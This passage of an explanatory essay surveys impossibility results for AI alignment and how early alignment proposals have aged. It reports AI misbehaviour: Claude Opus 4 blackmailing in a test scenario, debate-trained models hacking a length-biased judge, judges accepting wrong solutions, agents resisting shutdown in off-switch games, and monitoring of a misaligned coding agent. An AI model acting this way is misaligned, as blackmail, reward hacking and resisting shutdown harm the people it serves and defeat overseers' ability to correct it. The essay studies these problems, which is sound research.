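A series of correct decisions about the limited score can still make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example, shown here for ten tasks. The original agent solves all of them, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to solve another.

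| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Failed | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This failure to tile involves neither self-reference nor an agent trying to cheat. It is also easier to imagine in practice than a program written to contradict its own gate, since developers often test AI agents under a time limit. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. They leave open how quickly such losses could build up if the system proposing the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

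## Undecidability, complexity and the cost of agreeing on values

The theorem about gates for self-improving agents, like many older results in computer science, covers all programs at once. Developers only have to judge the system they have built, and they can choose to build one that is easy to check. Such limits matter to them only if the programs they want are among the hard cases, or if avoiding the hard cases would mean giving up too much.

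### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem, and they call a problem undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any question whose answer depends only on a program's outputs for each input, not on how its code is written, and is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others.

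The proof shows that anyone who could answer such a question could also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever publish a bank's passwords. To find out whether some program Q stops, write a new program that does the following:

1. Run Q in isolation, so that Q itself can't publish anything.
2. If Q stops, publish the passwords.

The new program publishes the passwords exactly when Q stops, so the checker's verdict on it would settle whether Q stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every Q, so the checker can't exist. For other properties, step 2 runs a program that has the property in question. (If a program that runs forever and outputs nothing already has the property, step 2 runs one that lacks it.)

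Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to harm. Strict containment would need a program that predicts whether an AI system will hurt people. Alfonseca and colleagues replace the passwords with a harmful act to show that no program can do this in every case. They assume that a superintelligence includes every program that can run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any program.

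With enough memory, an ordinary laptop meets that condition too. Nobody can write a perfect detector of harmful software, yet people use laptops fairly safely by limiting what they install and what each program may do. The theorem also allows a checker that stops all harmful programs by blocking everything it can't prove harmless, but such a checker also blocks some harmless programs.

The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, therefore goes further than the proof. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge, made a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), explaining that the argument does not rule out practical work on making future systems safe.

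### Programs built to be checkable

Designers can avoid the undecidable cases by building only programs whose safety follows from how they were built. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes starting with a few components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, suppose every speed command to a robot arm passes through a limiter that caps it at one metre per second. The arm then stays within the limit even if nobody can predict what the program sending the commands will do.

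The paper treats neural networks as a special case. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. Alignment is then decidable in principle, because someone could try every input. But a model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. The paper therefore suggests checking each output as the network produces it, which requires a "judge" that recognises bad outputs. A judge for speed is easy to write, but a judge for harm requires a definition of harm, which is much of the original problem.

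Guaranteeing that a program stops does not make its safety decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program, Q, for n steps, and publish the passwords if Q has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it is safe for every n only if Q never stops, so its safety is as hard to decide as the halting problem. Designers also have to limit the inputs or build safety into the program.

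Restricting programs also reduces their generality. Suppose every program in a language stops, and the programs are numbered. A program that, given n, runs the n-th program on the input n and adds 1 to the result also always stops, but it differs from every program in the language on at least one input, so the language can't express it. Few people would need that program, but a time limit is a more serious restriction for an agent that has to work for weeks.

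Such agents repeatedly feed a network's output back into it, which can make even a tiny network hard to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verifying networks only four units wide gets harder as the permitted number of rounds grows, and becomes undecidable when there is no limit.

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking these undecidability theorems do not apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will loop forever. An observer could therefore tell whether a program halts by waiting long enough. But with 1,000 bits, that could mean waiting through about 10^301 states, so what matters for real systems is how long a check takes.

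### Certifying a network

Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that meet this standard, and NP is the class of those where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so if anyone found a fast method for one, P would equal NP. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

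Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, is NP-complete. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 100 units could have up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A verifier may have to consider a large share of them.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses this result and Rice's theorem to argue that no method of certifying alignment can have all three of these qualities:

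- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, for all possible inputs.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

Developers can have any two:

| What they give up | Example | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Solvers that search all the cases | Correct answers for small networks, but possibly after an exponentially long search |
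| Completeness | Tools that calculate bounds on a network's output | No false certificates, but no verdict on some safe systems |
| Soundness | Benchmarks, RLHF scores and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | A quick verdict that may pass a misaligned system |

Agarwal tested the second option on a network with 32 hidden units that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The tool calculated the range of values each layer could produce. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Such tools lose precision because they don't track how quantities are related. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, they may calculate that x − x is between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

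The undecidability argument doesn't apply to today's language models. As Agarwal notes, a deployed model with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision cannot run every program, so only the NP-hardness result applies. That result concerns the hardest networks, and it holds only if P and NP differ.

Another argument in the paper doesn't depend on P and NP. Suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The program is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so θ can be at most 0.05. Two programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A tester who tries no input in that range can't tell which program is aligned, and so has to reject both or risk certifying the misaligned one.

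This is a good argument about testing, but it depends on the unstated premise that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. A verifier that can read the program could just look up θ. Agarwal concludes that this second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. That is wrong for verifiers that can read a network's weights, because the problem Katz and colleagues studied would have a fast solution if P equalled NP. Developers can read their own models' weights, although they can't yet interpret most of what they find.

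A developer who gives up soundness can still gather useful statistical evidence. If they test a system on three million randomly chosen real inputs and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, but only if later inputs resemble the tested ones. Großmann also cites a proof that for some models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

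### How much communication agreement takes

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems would have to tell each other to become aligned. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective is a function that gives each of D possible states of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state the world is in. They exchange messages about the scores they expect, and update their beliefs after each message. They are aligned once their expected scores for every objective differ by no more than a small amount ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

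Perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can always get there. The number of messages they need is at most a constant multiplied by

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²·δ²)

The first term covers the messages needed to reach shared starting beliefs, and the second covers those needed to reach agreement from there. For two agents and one objective, the formula simplifies to D + 1/(ε²·δ²), leaving out constants. Suppose the score depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, so D is 2³⁰, and that ε and δ are both 0.1. The first term is then 1,073,741,824 and the second is 10,000, so nearly all the messages are needed because the agents start with different beliefs. Agents that already shared starting beliefs would need only about 10,000 messages, however many states there were.

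That is an upper bound, meaning a known method never needs more. Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which no method covered by the bounds' premises can beat in the worst case. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start, and constants are again omitted.

| Additional premises | Minimum cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | M·N²·log(1/ε) bits |
| The agents' beliefs end up sufficiently closer together than they began | M·N²·(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
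| Each bit changes the agents' beliefs only gradually, and they first build shared beliefs by a particular method | M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| The agents learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling | 1/ν samples |

The first lower bound applies to every possible way of communicating, even for ideal agents with perfect communication. Nayebi takes it to show that encoding all human values is intractable. But with 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.1, the bound is only about 33 million bits, or four megabytes. It becomes enormous only when the number of objectives is enormous. If every state needed its own objective, two agents would have to exchange about 14 billion bits when states are described by 30 yes-or-no facts, and more than 10^31 bits when they are described by 100. The theorem doesn't show whether human values require that many objectives, which depends on facts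 about people.

The third bound grows with the number of states even when there are only a few objectives, but it requires more premises. One that isn't in the table is that the agents' initial knowledge has to fit together in a particular way.

The sampling bound means that if two agents disagree only about an event with a one-in-a-million chance, they will probably need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because training will miss some rare and dangerous states. The bound supports the claim that training will miss some of these states, but it doesn't show that a system will find and exploit them.

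For agents with limited computing power, the paper gives an example in which the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents with shared starting beliefs. But this figure comes from an upper bound for one method, so a different method might be much faster.

The framework's definition of alignment is also unusual because all the agents score each state with the same function and disagree only about which state they are in. This doesn't cover two people who know the same facts but want different things, unless their conflict is modeled as a difference in belief. A person and an AI system could also agree on a bad plan, so agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

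Nayebi thinks alignment remains feasible under some conditions, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives that most people accept and using methods that exploit a task's structure. Nayebi also recommends concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, because covering every state equally would take too much work.

### A short list of values for corrigibility

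In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes such a small set for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction that Soares and colleagues described in 2015. The agent has five separate scores, in strict order of priority:

1. Deferring to people.
2. Keeping its off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Limiting its side effects.
5. Doing its task.

The agent never sacrifices a higher-priority score to improve a lower-priority one. Developers could achieve this with weights if each score has a limited range. Suppose the task score runs from 0 to 1 and any failure to defer lowers the deference score by at least 0.1. If deference has a weight of 11, a failure lowers the total by at least 1.1, which is more than the task score can add. With a single reward that has no such limits, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the loss from ignoring the off switch.

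Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in an extended version of the off-switch game that Garber and colleagues studied. In their game, an assistant that shared the person's goal could do better by acting without asking. Nayebi's agent asks anyway, because it puts deference before the task. An agent that simply puts obedience first, as Benavoli and colleagues proposed, may still talk people out of shutting it down. Nayebi's middle priorities help because an agent that values honesty and small side effects above its task has less freedom to do so.

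The result shows that the lower bounds do not rule out every useful goal, but it assumes that developers can define the five scores and train an agent to follow them. Nayebi also bounds how much the risk of failure grows if the agent learns the scores imperfectly.

Nayebi proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will stay corrigible forever. But auditing the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

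### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures?

A conditional lower bound proves that a task is hard if some unproved conjecture is true. It can lose its support without anyone finding a mistake in it. This happened to many results on October 26, 2026, when OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes the AI's computer-checked proof, and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

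The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of requirements such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every requirement. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows exponentially, like 2^(cn) for some positive number c. The refutations show that it does not. In Anthropic's title, o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

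An algorithm of this kind can still be far too slow to make 3-SAT tractable. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 2^√n steps. With 10,000 variables, it would need 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, instead of 2^10,000. An algorithm that took n³ steps would need only 10^12. The refutation leaves P versus NP open, and 3-SAT is still NP-complete.

The main alignment results did not rely on the hypothesis:

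| Result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues on predicting harm | None |
| Agarwal on systems that can run any program | None |
| Agarwal on verifiers that only try inputs | None |
| Nayebi's lower bounds | None, because they count bits or samples and not computing time |
| Agarwal on feedforward networks | P ≠ NP |

A result that doesn't depend on a conjecture can still have other premises that fail, as in the table's third row. Some hardness results, like undecidability results, need no conjecture. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that verifying simple properties of a simplified type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. That class provably includes problems with no polynomial-time solution, so the verification problem would be hard even if P equalled NP. By contrast, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves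 that checking some safety requirements is PSPACE-hard even for finite systems. This makes the checks intractable only if PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, differs from P, which nobody has proved either.

Claims that a task takes exponential time need the most care. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) argues that RLHF would need a number of operations exponential in the complexity of the context if it had to both represent the whole world's values accurately and resist manipulation. P ≠ NP alone would not establish this, since it rules out polynomial time but allows running times between polynomial and exponential. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, a bound that relied on it would need a new proof, but a bound derived by counting samples or inputs would still hold.

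### A definition that makes every network unsafe

Yao (2025) reaches a much broader conclusion in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, arguing that every useful universal approximator has catastrophic failures almost everywhere. A universal approximator is a system, such as a neural network, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Yao also rejects interpretability research, automated safety checks and the use of AI in alignment research, on the grounds that each would need a universal approximator and so would fail too.

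The argument depends on Yao's definition of a catastrophe as a place where a network's behaviour changes sharply. In a ReLU network, every boundary where a unit switches on or off counts as one. The simplest such unit outputs 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its boundary is at 0. Crossing that boundary is harmless, since moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 only raises the output from 0 to 0.01.

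Yao calculates that a network with 100 units and two inputs is "catastrophically unstable" over more than 40% of its input space. The formula uses the number of units but does not account for what the network does with them. If all the weights in the final layer were zero, the network would give the same answer to every input, yet the formula would produce the same result. In another example, the largest safe network has about 0.00003 units, so even a network with one unit would be unsafe.

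Sharp changes can also be exactly what people want. A thermostat's abrupt switch at 70°F, for example, is the whole point of the device.

Yao extends the argument to smooth networks by misreading a theorem of Hassler Whitney as showing that almost every smooth function has these points throughout its domain. Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds only along curves and cusps only at isolated points, so most of the plane has neither.

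The problem behind the paper is real, since researchers can often find tiny changes to an image or text that make a network give a badly wrong answer. But the evidence for this weakness comes from the networks they have tested, and it doesn't follow from counting boundaries.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) includes a more standard result, that verifying whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. Like the NP-hardness of checking networks, this is a worst-case result, and it makes verification intractable only if P ≠ NP. The paper also claims that safe behaviour is vanishingly rare, but this again depends on a definition. One theorem assumes that exactly one of all possible behaviours is safe. With two yes-or-no inputs there are four situations, and a system that answers yes or no in each has 16 possible behaviours, so only one in 16 is safe. With four inputs, only one in 65,536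 is safe. But if only one situation were dangerous and the system could safely answer either way in the others, half of all behaviours would be safe, however many inputs there were.

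## How results from before language models have aged

A proved theorem can't become false, so whether it has aged well has to depend on something else. There are three reasonable criteria:

- Fit: its premises still describe leading AI systems.
- Use: researchers or AI companies still work with it, and don't just cite it.
- Influence: it has changed how somebody builds a system.

The same criteria apply to constructive proposals, because they have premises too. A method that learns from human judgements, for example, assumes that people can judge the results. Researchers made the best-known proposals between 2015 and 2018, when leading AI systems played board games and labelled pictures.

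### RLHF

RLHF is the strongest counterexample to the claim that negative results have aged better. Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017 for video games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and it has influenced how companies build AI far more than any theorem about alignment has.

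Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts this history in *What just happened?*, a 2026 series of essays. Ngo doubts that RLHF was a success for alignment, because people who only wanted to make AI more capable would have done much the same work, and because ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano thinks RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than Ngo's argument implies, because training on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect. Ngo replies that raters preferred a version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model with over 100 times as many parameters.

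Training has since expanded beyond RLHF but still uses it. Soon after ChatGPT's release, RLHF made up all of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now describes it as one of three types of post-training, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. People are also no longer the only good source of feedback, and Lambert explains that AI models can produce training data much more cheaply. But he says that models that learn to reason from checkable problems still need large amounts of RLHF.

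Anthropic explains in *Teaching Claude why* that most of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on conversations without tool use. This had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. In the fictional blackmail scenario described earlier, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic now thinks this behaviour came largely from pretraining and that RLHF failed to remove it.

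The company then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three similar scenarios:

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| The same examples, with the AI's reasoning about its values | 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3% |

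The advice examples differed most from the tests and needed 28 times less text, so they are the best evidence that the model learned something general. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic still has crowd workers compare answers, but it no longer relies on RLHF alone.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer while a person judges, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. A board game shows why this might work. Nobody can check every possible game to find out whether White can always win from some position, but if two perfect players play it out, a spectator only has to see who wins.

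*The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that a judge who can do only polynomial-time checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. The debaters have to play perfectly, and the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the problem. This theorem is about what is possible, but it is as permanent as any impossibility theorem.

Real debaters don't play perfectly. A dishonest one can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 protocol that made progress on this problem and proposes a new protocol. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on learning. A proof that a judge can check an answer doesn't show that training will produce a model that gives correct answers.

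Early experiments with debate were discouraging. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to reading questions. A 2023 study found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

The best recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters.) The model being trained plays both Alice, who solves each problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge votes eight times. If Alice wins six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

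Without Bob, Alice increasingly wrote wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward rose while accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. These are the peaks on problems that did not appear in training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

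Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more, because developers who have to rely on a judge usually don't know the correct answers and can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The results depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote much longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to this kind of hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also mention a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge.

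How well debate works also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefited from debate, especially if they had been less confident beforehand. The effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. The human results are encouraging for the original proposal, which had a human judge, but developers would need AI judges to train models on millions of debates.

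### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues also proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person splits a hard task into easier tasks, AI assistants complete the easier ones, and the person combines the results. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined result directly, and the person uses that assistant for still harder tasks.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) points out that people find it hard to split up complex tasks at scale, and proposes training a strong AI to do the splitting so that a human-level AI can judge each part. Ngo, following Yudkowsky, objects instead that the hard part of the problem may lie in how the assistants interact, even if each is safe alone.

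Today's reasoning models resemble amplification in that they work through a problem in steps, and developers use the results to train them further. But the reward often comes from checking the final answer, and nobody has to approve the steps. Amplification was meant to be safe because people would direct the work at every stage, so this similarity is weak evidence that the proposal has aged well.

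### Assistance games

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The framework describes games in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Researchers now usually call these assistance games.

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny examples. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Planning with an unknown goal takes too much computation in general, and the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. That model is the premise that the value-inference theorem showed was missing. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* uses a game with more than 10^400, in which the assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan.

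They first tried PPO, a standard training method. Most guesses put a block in the wrong place and lost reward, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and uses the predictions to search for a good move. These are the results with a simulated player:

| Assistant | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
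|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues would like assistance games to replace RLHF in language models, but what someone wants from a conversation is still much harder to define than a house plan. Theoretical work continues too, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate over repeated games.

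### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what people do. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. If q is 1%, the quantilizer will take an action that people take once in a million cases at most once in 10,000.

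This limit prevents a failure that the KL penalty in RLHF allows. In the most extreme example of a heavy-tailed reward given earlier, a model made absurd answers ten million times as likely with almost no penalty. A quantilizer with a q of 1% could make them at most 100 times as likely. But the limit applies to each choice separately, so a harmful sequence of three actions could become a million times as likely. The guarantee is also weaker if the source itself is more likely to choose harmful actions.

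*MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking over several steps, cites both Taylor's paper and the 2015 corrigibility paper, but a citation is weak evidence of use. Best-of-N sampling is a closer match in current practice. A model writes N answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer has to be among the N to win, so this method can multiply its probability by at most N. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with a q of 1%. This shows that Taylor's mathematics still applies, but not that it influenced developers, who could easily have thought of best-of-N without her work.

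The limit doesn't prevent all reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a reward model may be accurate only for typical answers, and lowers the scores of unusual ones to compensate.

### Impact measures

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing its surroundings more than it needs to. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, the agent compares each action with doing nothing:

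adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in how well it could achieve other goals) / (how well it could achieve them after doing nothing)

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box straight across a room, which breaks a vase, or 9 for walking round it. The designers have listed two other goals, reaching the door and arranging flowers. If the robot did nothing, it could still earn 10 points for reaching the door and 8 for arranging flowers. Breaking the vase leaves the door score at 10 but reduces the flower score to 0, a total change of 8. With λ set to 5, the direct route is worth 10 − 5 × 8/18, or about 7.8, so the robot walks round.

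*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) found that such measures worked only in simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because the agent has to observe the state of its surroundings. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since adapted the method to language-model agents. They replace the exact values of other goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust λ as the agent works. If the target is a violation rate of 5%, each violation raises λ 19 times as much as a safe action lowers it, so the changes cancel out when one action in 20 is a violation.

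Weaker overseers restrained a deliberately misaligned coding agent this way, and violation rates came close to the targets. But λ rises only when someone notices a violation, and a 5% target does not protect against a single irreversible disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes a similar comparison with inaction for judging how badly an agent has performed.

### The negative results beside them

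The first six rows of this table are constructive proposals and the others are negative results.

| Result | Fit with leading systems | Present use | Influence on designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (2017) | Partial: raters can't judge everything agents do | Standard part of training | Most AI assistants |
| Debate (2018) | Partial: debaters and judges make mistakes | Proofs and training experiments | Experimental models |
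| Iterated amplification (2018) | Poor: people struggle to split complex tasks | Research on splitting tasks | None clear |
| Assistance games (2016) | Partial: they need a good model of the user | Proofs and experiments | Experimental assistants |
| Quantilizers (2015) | Good for single answers from a safe source | Mostly citations | None clear |
| Impact measures (to 2020) | Poor in their original form | Oversight of AI agents | Experimental agents |
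| Arrow's theorem (1950) | Good for reward models that pool rankings | Theory of RLHF | Experimental training methods |
| Rice's theorem (1953) | Indirect: real computers have finite memory | Arguments about guarantees | Proposals for checkable programs |
| Löbian obstacle (2013) | Poor: models don't approve successors by proof | Research on self-improvement | None in leading systems |
| Corrigibility problems (2015) | Uncertain: models may not maximise utility | Theory and shutdown tests | Experimental agents |
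| Value-inference theorem (2018) | Good: choices alone don't reveal biases | Research on biased feedback | Experimental reward models |
| Forms of Goodhart's law (2018) | Good, but loosely defined | Explaining reward hacking | None clear |
| Power-seeking theorems (2019) | Doubtful: training favours some goals | Disputes about shutdown | None clear |

Some negative results led to constructive ones. For example, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for making certain goals corrigible, with a proof that it works.

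### What the people involved think now

MIRI did much of the early work on negative results. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the formal theory of reasoning and decision-making that includes the Löbian obstacle. It moved much of its effort to new research directions in 2017 and scaled those back in 2020. In 2024 it parted ways with its agent foundations researchers, as *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* reports. One reader, who thought MIRI was mainly campaigning for a pause in AI development, found this surprising because a pause would be meant to give such research more time.

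Critics think the early theorists misjudged how people would build AI. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* takes an example from Bostrom, who imagined that to get a program written, a person would have to give the AI a formal test of success, and the AI would then search for anything that passed. People now describe the program in ordinary language, and a model usually understands what they mean. The essay calls Bostrom's picture a relic of a time when explicit utility maximisers were the easiest kind of advanced AI to imagine. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett makes a related criticism of early MIRI writing.

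MIRI's researchers had a partial answer to the objection that their work matched real systems poorly. According to Ngo, Soares explained in 2015 that they looked for problems they couldn't solve even in a much simpler version of the task, so the mismatch was deliberate. But failing at a simple problem is informative only if the real problem includes it, and language models don't have to solve the Löbian obstacle before they can do anything else.

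In *What just happened?*, Ngo still defends agent foundations as the only part of the field that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. One reader, who had contributed the main result to work on cooperation through Löb's theorem, saw little connection with the AI that companies are building now and described agent foundations as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another thought that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano, who expected advanced AI to come from scaling up existing methods. Ngo accepts that their prediction was right but not that this justifies their research strategy, and now hopes to apply agent foundations to neural networks.

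Readers also argued about whether theory could have come first. One pointed out that people used steam engines for over a century before thermodynamics explained them. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. Both seem to be right, and the example supports doing theory and engineering together.

### Which record is better?

Any comparison of how theorems and training methods have aged is biased, because people remember RLHF for working and Arrow's theorem for being famous, and forget the theorems and methods that led nowhere. Vague results also get credit too easily. For example, almost any failure of a proxy fits one of the four forms of Goodhart's law once it has happened, whereas a theorem with exact premises can turn out not to apply.

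A proposal can also fail in more ways than an impossibility theorem, which only needs a correct proof. For RLHF to work, people's judgements had to be good enough, a reward model had to extend them to new answers, and training had to stay stable. But RLHF made products better, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for its development. A theorem can also have influence by leading someone not to build something, but then there is no system to show that influence.

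Arrow's theorem and the value-inference theorem, both negative results, applied to RLHF without any changes, while researchers had to rebuild most of the proposals to use them with current models. The proposals have still clearly had more influence, but almost entirely through RLHF, which alone has changed more systems than all the theorems together. Apart from RLHF, neither the proposals nor the theorems have changed much beyond experimental systems.

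Whether a result outlasts a change of architecture depends on whether its assumptions hold for the new systems, which depends little on whether the result is negative. Arrow's impossibility theorem needs only rankings, and the quantilizer's guarantee, a positive result, needs only a source of possible actions, so both still apply. The Löbian obstacle, a negative result, assumed agents that reason by proof, and the first impact measures assumed agents that could calculate exact values for every action, neither of which describes a language model.
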